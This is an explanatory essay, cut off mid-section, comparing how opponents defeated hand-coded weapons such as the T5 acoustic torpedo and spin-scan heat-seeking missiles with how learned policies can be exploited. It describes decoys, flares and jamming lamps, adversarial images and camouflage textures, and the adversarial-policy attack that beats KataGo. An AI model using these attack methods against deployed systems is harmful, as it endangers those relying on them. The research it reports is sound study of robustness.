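# Learned autonomous policies and hand-coded military systems: which lessons about exploitation carry over

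## What separates a learned policy from hand-coded military logic?

Automated weapons carry out part of a military task, such as steering towards a target or choosing when to fire, without a person directing each step. For most of their history they have followed hand-coded logic, meaning rules, thresholds or circuits that engineers wrote down before the weapon entered service. Rigid doctrine also counts, because a crew that must follow a staff officer's procedure to the letter behaves much like a machine running a program. A well-known weakness of fixed rules is that once the opponent (the side trying to defeat the system) works out the rule, it can predict what the system will do and set up situations where that is the wrong response, sometimes before the owner (the side fielding the system) notices.

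Some newer systems get part of their behaviour from a neural network, a program that engineers train on data or in simulation. The engineers design the training but do not write the resulting behaviour, and often they cannot state it as a rule afterwards.

### Rules and weights

A homing rule is one of the simplest pieces of hand-coded logic: if the signal exceeds a threshold, turn towards it. A weapon with a sensor on each side compares both readings with a threshold that an engineer chose, and moves its rudder accordingly. The whole behaviour fits on one line, so anyone who has that line knows which sources will attract the weapon, and that a decoy above the threshold will attract it just as a real target would.

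A neural network can do the same job from the same readings. Each unit in its first layer multiplies the readings by numbers, adds the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple function. With two readings, x₁ and x₂, a unit computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where b is the offset and f might give zero whenever the sum is negative. The w's and b are the weights, which are set by training and determine what the network does. Each later layer takes the outputs of earlier ones as its inputs, and the last layer gives the steering command. The resulting mapping from what the system senses to what it does is called a learned policy, because it was produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

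A single unit is hardly different from the engineer's rule, because b works as a threshold. The difference grows with size, because a practical network has thousands or millions of weights and one weight seldom means anything by itself. Reading the weights therefore does not reveal the behaviour the way reading the homing rule does.

### How training sets the weights

The usual way to train a network to recognise objects is supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers, such as a large set of images labelled "truck", "tank" or "neither". The network makes a guess for one image, and a program measures how far the guess is from the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network usually gives the right answer on images like those in the training set.

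The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile has a recogniser of this type, which its makers trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that these would fill less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon. The frame count cannot settle this, because well-chosen stills cover far more situations than the same number of frames of continuous film. It also doesn't measure how closely the images resemble the battlefield, which matters more.

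Nobody can label the correct control positions for every instant of a dogfight, so engineers use reinforcement learning for tasks like this. A program, called an agent, acts by trial and error, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe a military use of this method in unusual detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They built an agent for Lockheed Martin's entry in a simulated dogfighting competition held in 2020 by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

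Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and set its own ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator awarded points only for damage. An aircraft did damage when its opponent was within a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage rate was (3000 − d)/2500 per second, falling from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An untrained agent may never get its opponent into that cone, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. The team therefore added intermediate rewards for getting behind the other aircraft and then closing in, and penalties for flying too low or letting the opponent line up a shot. Fighter pilots helped design some of these. The agent learned its manoeuvres by pursuing aims that people had written, drawing on existing doctrine.

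The agent also trained against a range of opponents. The first were easy ones with scripted behaviour, and once the agent was winning more than half its matches, the team brought in harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent. Training used thirty opponents in addition to self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself so that the opposition improves as it does. The program selected difficult opponents more often than easy ones.

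The result was four networks. One learned to gain a position behind the enemy, one to shoot aggressively and one to shoot conservatively, while the fourth chose among them ten times a second. Each of the first three had 12,288 units in its hidden layer, which implies several hundred thousand weights, and took up to a month to train. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) used a similar arrangement for larger simulated battles. Its "commander" network switches each aircraft between attacking, seeking a position and fleeing, and it won 80 per cent of ten-against-ten fights. The enemies chose among the same three behaviours at fixed rates of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, so the figure measures skill against opponents that did not search for the commander's faults.

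### What the word "autonomous" hides

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets without human input at the time, does not mention learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes critics' complaint that the definition may cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It counts the Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking weapon from the late 1980s, as a conventional system with simple tracking functions. A weapon can thus be fully autonomous without any learned component, while a drone that a person pilots for nearly the whole flight may carry a neural network.

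It is more useful to ask whether engineers trained the system's perception, its decisions, or both. Learned perception turns sensor data into a description, for example by labeling a patch of a camera image as a truck. Learned decisions turn a description of the situation into an action, as when the AlphaDogfight agent pulled into a turn. Either can fail while the other works. Lockheed Martin's agent needed almost no perception, because the simulator supplied the opponent's exact coordinates.

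Many systems are hybrids that place a learned recogniser inside hand-written mission logic. For example, the network locates a vehicle, and ordinary guidance code steers towards it under conditions a programmer or operator set in advance. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Palantir's intelligence analysis platform, MetaConstellation, also works this way. Trained models pick out objects in images, and the software sends an alert when the findings satisfy rules the user has written.

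The arrangement can also be reversed, with a learned pilot operating inside hand-written limits. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software, while a designed filter checked its commands. Such a filter calculates whether a backup manoeuvre would still bring the aircraft to safety, and alters the command if it would not. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a related filter in flight on the real aircraft. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to breach the safety limits. A human gave the commands in those flights, so they tested the filter but not its use with a network.

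Hybrid systems, which combine hand-coded rules with a learned policy, complicate any contrast between old and new systems. The history of fixed rules applies directly to the hand-coded part, so only the learned part needs a separate argument.

Policies also differ in whether they keep learning once in use. An adaptive policy continues to update its weights, while a frozen one does not. A frozen policy can still take different actions in response to different inputs, and if its network has a memory, it can respond to something that happened a minute ago. But it cannot learn from the consequences of a mistake to stop making it.

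Owners can, however, replace a frozen policy between missions, so the system can change over a campaign even though it stays fixed during each sortie. Flying Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that during the X-62A's early flights, engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes something roughly similar in Ukraine, where people still need to modify and retrain the models on machine-learning drones for new or complex surroundings.

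Even frozen copies of a learned policy may not behave identically. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At fifty decisions a second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team cut off the surplus decimal places to remedy this.

### What was in service by late 2026

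Machine learning in fielded weapons is mostly limited to recognising a target and guiding the weapon over the last stretch towards it. In Ukraine, its main purpose has been to counter jamming. An operator picks the target, the drone stores its image, and if the radio link fails, the drone can steer itself the rest of the way. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using drones with AI or machine learning at scale.

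That judgement is now dated. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Russia was fitting Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers made by NVIDIA, to several types of strike weapon with machine vision. On 2 December Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade has tested AI navigation for a ground robot during a combat mission.

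Accounts like these rarely make clear how much of the behaviour is learned. "Machine vision" can mean a trained network or an older method of matching images, and a manufacturer has reasons to call either one AI. The same caution applies to the list of 26 military systems with AI features that Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled from public data for 2019 to 2024. Fourteen of the systems were deployed. All the deployed aircraft were drones, and most were either loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target, then crash into it) or surveillance drones. The autonomous "wingman" and the optionally crewed fighter were still in development.

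### Learned manoeuvre in air combat

The best public record of learned decisions comes from air combat, where the work was still experimental in late 2026. That record began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs ranging from rule-based to fully learned. In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems, a small contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event. Lockheed Martin's agent came second in the tournament and beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course by the same score. All of these fights took place in a simulator with perfect information.

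According to DefenseScoop (2024), 21 real flights followed on the X-62A between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with the first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a crewed one. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots on board never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Until then, high risk had kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems.

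These were controlled tests, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what the X-62A still lacked in May 2025: real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The programme has since partly addressed the lack of real-world sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how, in April 2026, an agent on the X-62A intercepted an airborne target using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. In February, Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* had covered the company's announcement of flights in which an agent performed missile-evasion manoeuvres.

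Learned agents have also flown other aircraft. In May and June 2025 the German company Helsing flew Centaur, an agent trained by self-play, on a Swedish Gripen E fighter against another Gripen flown by a human. Helsing (2025) says the agent manoeuvred beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors, and told its own pilot when to fire. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit. By September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI and combat at longer range as the next step. All these programmes kept a pilot on board, ready to take over.

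### One kind of evidence, several kinds of system

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always hold for another, and the same is true of claims about exploitation. An opponent might defeat a drone's truck recogniser by changing the truck's appearance. A change in appearance would not have affected the AlphaDogfight agent, which had no camera, but an unfamiliar flight path might have defeated it. The X-62A's agent became vulnerable to both methods when it began taking target data from a real infrared sensor. So experiments on image recognition apply closely to the weapons now in service, and experiments on game-playing agents apply closely to learned manoeuvre, but each has only indirect relevance to the other case.

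Mapping a system also differs from gaming it. Mapping means learning how the system responds to inputs well enough to predict it, and gaming means using that knowledge to make the system fail or waste its effort. With the homing rule, mapping leads almost directly to gaming, because an opponent who knows the threshold only has to build something that exceeds it. With other systems, an opponent may manage only one of the two. A pilot might predict exactly how an AI-controlled fighter will turn and still lose because no manoeuvre available to them beats the turn. Another opponent might find one input that reliably defeats a recogniser while knowing almost nothing else about it.

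Opponents of hand-coded systems could often work out the fixed rules and exploit them. A learned policy has no written rule to steal, and its owner can retrain it, but it may also contain unintended failures that an opponent with a copy can easily search for in simulation. These differences raise the question of whether the long record of opponents exploiting fixed rules is a good guide to what will happen to learned policies.

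## How did opponents discover and defeat hand-coded rules?

The German T5 acoustic torpedo of 1943 and early heat-seeking missiles both steered by rules that can be stated in a sentence or two. Opponents defeated both with cheap decoys, sometimes without knowing the rule. The US Navy has released accounts detailed enough to follow both contests step by step.

### The T5 torpedo's rule

Ordinary torpedoes in the Second World War usually ran straight after launch, so small, fast escort ships were hard to hit, especially when heading for the submarine. The T5 also ran straight at first, but after a few hundred metres it began steering by sound. It had two hydrophones (underwater microphones) in its nose, one pointing 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy study written soon after the war, describes how a circuit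 compared the sound levels on the two sides. The torpedo turned toward the louder side when the difference exceeded a set margin, and otherwise held whatever turn it was already making. Against ship noise the margin was 2 to 3 decibels, so one side had to receive between one and a half and two times as much sound power as the other.

A torpedo coming from ahead usually overshot the ship's stern. The ship was then behind the torpedo, where its hydrophones picked up very little, so the torpedo had to keep turning to face the ship again. For shots from behind, the crew set a switch before firing that made the torpedo return to its original course if it lost the sound.

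The noise came largely from bubbles collapsing around the propellers, and it grew quickly with a ship's speed. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, lists the T5's band as around 24.5 kilohertz, matching the noise of an escort's propellers at 10 to 18 knots. In American tests, captured T5s were most sensitive at about 27.5 kilohertz. The U-boat command's war diary, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, gives the same range of target speeds as NavWeaps. Slower ships were harder to detect, and a fast enough ship could outrun the torpedo.

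The diary also records that the German navy hurried the T5 into service. Its engineers had not expected to finish normal trials before early 1944, but U-boats were struggling against convoy escorts, so the commander-in-chief brought the date forward to 1 August 1943. Eighty torpedoes were ready by then.

### The Allied answers

U-boats first used the T5 in combat on 20 September 1943, at the start of a three-day attack on two North Atlantic convoys. They sank six merchant ships and three escorts, and damaged a fourth escort. The T5 accounted for the damaged escort and at least two of the sunken ones. The U-boat command overestimated the weapon from the start, crediting it with twelve destroyers and calculating that 13 of 24 shots had certainly hit. Crews had to dive after firing, so they could not watch the result. A British wartime guide, *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, said a T5 might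 also explode in a ship's wake or at the end of its run, which would explain part of the error.

The Allies responded within days. Canadian engineers began work on a noisemaker on 21 September. According to Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs*, the engineers tested it at sea the next day and were distributing 400 sets a few days later. Gregory writes in *Surface Ships defences* that the British decoy, Foxer, was available within two weeks of the first attack. Equipping the escort fleet took until about the end of the year.

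The Allies could respond this fast because they had already done much of the work. By early 1943 their intelligence indicated that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo, and American factories were making a decoy by July, two months before the T5's first combat use. The decoy, adapted from minesweeping equipment, consisted of two parallel steel bars that clashed together as a ship towed them, making far more noise than the ship itself. A Foxer set had two of these noisemakers, side by side about 200 yards astern, while American escorts towed one. The torpedo's rule was to turn towards the louder source, so it chased the decoy.

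Foxer also made escorts worse at their main job, because its noise interfered with the sonar they used to find submarines and gave the submarines early warning that a ship was coming. The towline restricted turning, and Gregory writes that the gear did not work adequately above 15 knots. The T5 could therefore help the U-boats even when it hit nothing, because escorts responded to the threat by towing a device that interfered with their own sonar.

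Crews had other options, but none was very good. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 made a ship so much quieter that the torpedo could detect it from only about a fifth of the distance, but it also made the ship an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. A sharp turn could keep a ship out of detection range if the crew knew early enough where the submarine was, but it delayed their attack on the submarine.

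A ship could also outrun the T5 torpedo. The Allies first thought this required about 20 knots, raised the figure to 25 as reports came in of a torpedo that ran at 24½, and returned to 20 after testing captured examples. The torpedo weaved as it homed, which reduced its effective speed in a chase from astern to about 19½ knots. Until those tests, a captain making 22 knots could not know whether he was safe, and rumours of a 30-knot version added to the uncertainty.

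### A decoy that worked for an unknown reason

The choice between one noisemaker and two depended on how well the T5 picked up sound from behind, which the Allies did not know. A torpedo might pass over a single noisemaker, leaving it behind and the ship ahead. If the torpedo's hydrophones picked up little sound from behind, it would then home on the ship. With two noisemakers, one would still be off to the side after the torpedo passed the other. The Americans chose one because it was much easier to make and handle, and because most of their evidence suggested that one was enough. Some of that evidence was false, including a prisoner's report that the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides.

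In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5 torpedoes on board. Their measured response to the rear was 42 decibels below the maximum, but American calculations had assumed a drop of no more than 30. A single decoy now looked unsafe, yet in test runs that October it protected the ship well, except against shots from almost straight ahead. The torpedoes swung so widely that none passed directly over the decoy.

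Nobody could explain the swing until engineers finished analysing the electronics after the war. The noisemaker's clatter came in sharp peaks. Close to the decoy, these raised D, the difference between the two hydrophones' responses needed to reverse the rudder, from 2 or 3 decibels to more than 12. The responses never differed by more than 12, so the torpedo went on turning until the decoy was well off to one side and the signal had weakened. Neither the T5's designers nor the decoy's had planned this. Engineers had chosen every component of the circuit, yet it had the kind of unintended failure usually considered a special weakness of learned systems.

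The decoys' effect is hard to measure. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* counts 51 probable T5 hits by the end of the war, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships. Seven of those ships were towing a noisemaker. The navy had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed, so these numbers do not give a success rate. Gregory, citing German records, gives 77 hits from 464 shots, or 17 per cent, far below the 54 per cent that the U-boat command had calculated after the first battle. Duds and poor shots must account for some of the misses.

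The Germans knew about the decoys by June 1944, when a U-boat reported destroyers and steamers with "noise boxes", according to *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*. German engineers developed an improved seeker for a successor torpedo, the T11, which NavWeaps describes as less influenced by the Foxer decoy.

### How a spinning disc finds an aircraft

Heat-seeking missiles home on infrared radiation, which hot engines emit strongly. White (2012), in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, describes the early spin-scan design, which used a single detector. The detector measured how much radiation arrived but not where it came from. To find the direction, designers put a spinning patterned disc, called a reticle, in front of the detector and used a telescope to focus the scene onto the disc.

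Half of the disc has alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half is uniform and lets through about half the radiation. The detector's signal flickers while the spoked half sweeps across the aircraft's image and stops flickering while the uniform half does. In one of White's examples, a disc with five spokes turns 100 times a second, which produces a flicker of 1,000 cycles a second in 100 separate bursts each second.

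The timing of the bursts gives the aircraft's direction, because an aircraft above the centre of view and one to the right meet the spokes at different moments in each turn. After filtering, the signal is a wave, A cos(2πft − φ), where f is the spin rate and φ is the aircraft's direction around the centre. The strength A depends on the aircraft's brightness and its distance from the centre, and falls to zero when the image is centred. The seeker's rule is to turn the telescope in direction φ until A is zero. A separate control then steers the missile to keep the bearing to the target constant, which puts it on a collision course. The spokes also reduce the signal from sunlit clouds, because a large image covers several spokes at once and flickers weakly.

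### Flares and lamps

The detector adds up everything that reaches it. If a flare of strength B appears in direction ψ, the signal becomes A cos(2πft − φ) + B cos(2πft − ψ). Two waves of the same frequency add up to one wave of that frequency, so the seeker behaves as though there were a single target somewhere between the aircraft and the flare. If the flare is three times as bright as the aircraft, this apparent target lies roughly three-quarters of the way from the aircraft to the flare. The telescope follows it as the flare falls away, until the aircraft leaves the telescope's view. Most of these missiles cannot search for a target again in flight.

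A lamp mounted on the aircraft lies in the same direction as the engines, so a steady lamp would only make the target brighter. But if the lamp pulses at the disc's spin rate, between the bursts from the engines, its signal is half a cycle out of step with theirs. The total is then (A − B) cos(2πft − φ). Once the lamp's amplitude B exceeds the engines' amplitude A, the sign reverses and the seeker turns away from the aircraft.

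Lamps can stay on for the whole flight, whereas an aircraft carries a limited number of flares and has to release them at the right time. But a lamp gets no feedback from the missile, so its pulses drift in and out of step with the seeker and help it part of the time. White warns that a weak lamp may be worse than none, because it lets the missile detect the aircraft from further away.

### How the seekers improved

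Missile designers countered jamming lamps by changing the scan. In a conical-scan seeker, the telescope points slightly to one side as it spins, so an aircraft far enough off centre drops out of view for part of each turn. A misleading pulse from the aircraft's lamp would have to arrive during that same part of the turn. In theory this made lamps useless, but stray reflections inside the optics still let some of their light through.

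American live firings in the early 1970s seemed to show that lamps could still beat the new scan. A target drone with its lamp on made 17 Redeye missiles miss, and the 18th hit after the testers switched the lamp off. White considers Redeye a poor test case, partly because its wide misses came from the overloading of an electronic stage that no other missile had. Later conical-scan missiles missed less often and by less.

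Flares required a different solution, the two-colour seeker, which measures two wavelength bands and rejects the source that appears hotter. A flare burns at several thousand degrees, so a larger share of its radiation is at short wavelengths than an aircraft's. Flare makers then used materials with a spectrum closer to an aircraft's. Aircraft can also release several kinds of flare together, because no fielded system could identify the type of incoming missile.

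The latest seekers White described in 2012 used an array of detectors, like the sensor in a camera. An array records where each source is, so the seeker has no disc whose timing a lamp can imitate. A processor can also use finer detail to separate aircraft from decoys. Aircraft defences moved to lasers, which deliver far more power to the seeker but need reliable launch warning and very accurate pointing.

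### Doctrine

Doctrine is also a rule, but the people who carry it out can depart from it. When the U-boat command called off the convoy attack on 23 September 1943, it added that boats in a good position should still take any chance to attack. An opponent who had correctly predicted the withdrawal could still have been attacked by one of those boats. Orders are also easier to change than circuits. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* mentions a report that U-boat crews later had orders not to fire a T5 near a noisemaker unless they were almost in the target's wake. But a crew that followed this order exactly would hold its fire from every other direction, so the decoy would have protected the ship without attracting a torpedo.

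### Five exploitation conditions

The outcome of both contests depended on the same five conditions: the system followed a compact rule, opponents could recover that rule, every copy of the system was identical, the system changed slowly, and opponents had a cheap physical way to trigger the failure.

The rules were simple enough to analyze on paper. American analysts used drawing templates to trace the T5's path around a ship and its decoy. They had to assume values for many of the torpedo's characteristics, including its speed, turning circle and hydrophone sensitivity, but the steering rule only compared two sound levels with the margin D. The spin-scan seeker's response to a flare is essentially the sum of two waves. Neither weapon chose its response at random, so an analyst who knew the rule could predict the turn.

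Having the weapon itself greatly helped opponents work out the rule it followed. Examining U-505's torpedoes settled questions about their hydrophones that a year of reports had left open, and a firing table from a U-boat scuttled off India confirmed the T5 torpedo's speed. White writes that an effective countermeasure requires detailed knowledge of the specific missile, above all of its tracker.

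Because copies of a weapon were nearly identical, two torpedoes from one submarine provided information about all the others. The Soviet Atoll missile was a near copy of the American Sidewinder, so American engineers could learn a lot about it by studying their own missile. They still had to be careful, as the Redeye tests show. The T5 torpedo came with two types of nose and two types of amplifier, and the British could not be sure that both amplifiers would produce the wide swing. When they adopted a single noisemaker in December 1944, they towed it at 400 yards to be safe.

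The weapons also changed slowly. The Canadians had a working decoy within days of the first attack, but T5s remained in use until the war ended about twenty months later. Sidewinder first saw combat in 1958, but a few spin-scan designs were still in service when White wrote in 2012, and the old lamps remained useful against them. Delay can also hurt the opponent. After the United States gave Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in 1986, the Soviets lost many aircraft and had to fly at night or at high altitude while they worked on better flares.

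Finally, the opponent could produce the misleading signal with a small device. One of the Canadian noisemakers weighed 36 kilograms and needed one person to launch it, and a standard US Navy flare is less than six inches long. Each had to resemble a ship or an aircraft only in the property that the seeker measured.

### Probing, intelligence and guesswork

The Allies learned more about these weapons' rules from prisoners, captured equipment and their own weapons than from probing them in combat. Repeated trials can locate a hidden threshold, but a convoy escort could not run them, and a torpedo that missed usually left no trace. An American homing torpedo, the Mark 24 or "FIDO", entered service shortly before the T5, and according to WW2DB, a history site, the organisation that developed it also developed the countermeasure. Experience of the design problem helped a great deal. In autumn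 1943, before they had a T5 to examine, American analysts worked out what a sensible designer would do. They assumed a rudder that stayed hard over and a margin of 3 decibels, and both guesses were close.

Other parts of the rule stayed unknown for a long time. In 1944, months after Foxer had gone to sea, the British guide still gave the T5's operating frequency only as probably between 1 and 50 kilohertz. Foxer worked anyway because its clatter was louder than a ship's noise across a very wide band. The Americans never ran tests with the second type of T5.

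The German navy had less success against Allied radar. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreakers, describes how Allied aircraft began using centimetre-wavelength radar, which the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect, in February and March 1943. The Germans first added a visual indicator to the receiver. This appeared to work for up to two months, because some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean were using signals that it could reveal. The Germans then suspected infrared detectors and covered submarines with absorbent paint, and also blamed radiation from their own receivers. They identified the real cause only by September, after about half a year of heavy losses. They had also taken more than a year to counter the older metre-wavelength radar, which Allied aircraft began using in early 1941. They captured a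 set in spring 1942, and by that summer their tests had shown that a simple receiver could give warning of it.

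## Do learned policies contain regularities that an opponent can discover?

The T5 torpedo and the spin-scan missile each followed a short rule because an engineer had to think of one and build a circuit for it. Training a neural network doesn't require anyone to devise a rule. It favours weights that give good answers by whatever means, and a network with millions of weights can encode many special cases that nobody could summarise. If learned policies are like that, opponents have no short rule to find, and one of the conditions that made hand-coded weapons exploitable is missing.

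### Failures that fit one input

Adversarial examples support this view. They are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets them wrong. For example, suppose a very simple recogniser multiplies each of an image's 100,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 10. Random speckle of the same strength would typically shift the total by about 0.03, because most of the changes would cancel out.

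Real recognisers have many layers, but software can still calculate which way to change each pixel of a given image, using the same mathematics that adjusts the weights in training. The result is a list of 100,000 pluses and minuses, which nobody could guess, remember or put into words. In a network with many layers, the list also differs from image to image.

Attackers can do something similar with solid objects. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a computer-optimised camouflage texture that disrupts the distance estimates a self-driving car makes from a pair of cameras. The texture makes an object blend into its background in those estimates. In tests, the car's software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

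A texture like this may be very useful to an opponent, but it is less informative than the T5's rule. An analyst who knew that the torpedo compared two sound levels could work out how it would respond to a ship, a decoy or both, at any distance. An opponent who has the texture knows only that it works on a certain model, and can't use it to predict how the model will respond to anything else.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

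The best evidence that learned policies contain discoverable regularities comes from the board game Go. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, and it plays far better than any human. Its neural network, trained by self-play, takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program usually searches ahead by trying promising moves and applying the network to the resulting positions. Each position examined counts as a "visit", so visits per move measure how much the program searches.

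Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Researchers call such a program an adversarial policy, or adversary, and call its target the victim. KataGo did not keep learning while the adversary trained. The attackers did not use KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position they chose (query access).

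The adversary started with random weights, partly to encourage it to try odd strategies. It played against KataGo rather than against itself, and it learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo's moves, not copy them.

The team also changed how the adversary searched. A program that practises against itself can use its own network to predict its opponent's next move, but this adversary had to plan against KataGo in particular. Whenever its search reached a KataGo turn, it therefore took the move from KataGo's network. The predictions were still imperfect because they left out KataGo's search.

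The researchers trained the adversary with a curriculum, bringing in harder opponents as it improved. Lockheed Martin's team did the same with its dogfighting agent. The adversary first played a version of KataGo from early in KataGo's own training. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version, and then to the latest version with more and more search.

The team's first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones across the rest of the board. KataGo's network estimated a better than 99.5 per cent chance of winning, by an average margin of about 134 points, and KataGo passed. The adversary then passed too. Under the computer scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for areas that contained stray enemy stones, and it lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary was trained with 0.13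 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. But it could not beat KataGo when KataGo searched with even 32 visits per move, and a hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing early stopped the attack completely.

The team then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule added, and it found a much more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues report these results for the new adversary against KataGo without the added rule:

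| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Training it took 14.0 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, or about 2,200 days on one data-centre graphics processor of the time.

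The adversary was still a weak Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server. If it had simply become stronger than KataGo, it would have beaten these people too, so it must have been exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, suggest that it relied almost entirely on one trap. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it usually won by more than 100 points, but the two losses shown were by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

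The results also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a policy than it would against perfect play. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### How KataGo loses a group it could save

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. If the opponent fills all of them, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually survives, so a good player has to judge liberties accurately.

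Wang and colleagues describe a typical game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 it began a small group in one quarter of the board that most players would consider dead. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded this group and joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary spent more than a hundred moves building a loose ring around KataGo's. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with one straightforward move that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo played elsewhere, lost the ring, and then lost the game.

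In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent until late on, and often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps, but not enough. With 500,000 visits of search, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600. But an adversary trained against deeper search set slower traps, which increased the average gap between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, a billion visits still produced a losing move.

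Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent computed its controls directly from its networks, without searching ahead. In that respect it was closer to the version of KataGo that played without search and lost every game than to the version that used search and won 28 per cent. But Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

People can also carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, worked out the method by studying the adversary's games. The player starts a small group for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo forms and makes its capture certain before KataGo responds to the danger. The player also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on a public server, and also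 won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack, including against other Go programs.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved* explains that human wins against KataGo matter because nobody can memorise a winning reply to every move it might make. What a person learns must therefore be compact enough to remember and general enough to apply to new positions. The same is true of a hand-coded rule that an opponent has worked out.

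### A counting rule that nobody wrote

In the same discussion, Wu suggests what rule the network might use. KataGo's network passes much of its information between neighbouring points, one step per layer, so it can count the liberties of a long group by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total *m* from one side and has *a* liberties of its own, it passes on *m* + *a*. Along a line of three stones with 2, 1 and 3 separate liberties, the totals are 2, 3 and 6, and the last is the group's liberty count. The method also works on a group with branches, because every branch ends.

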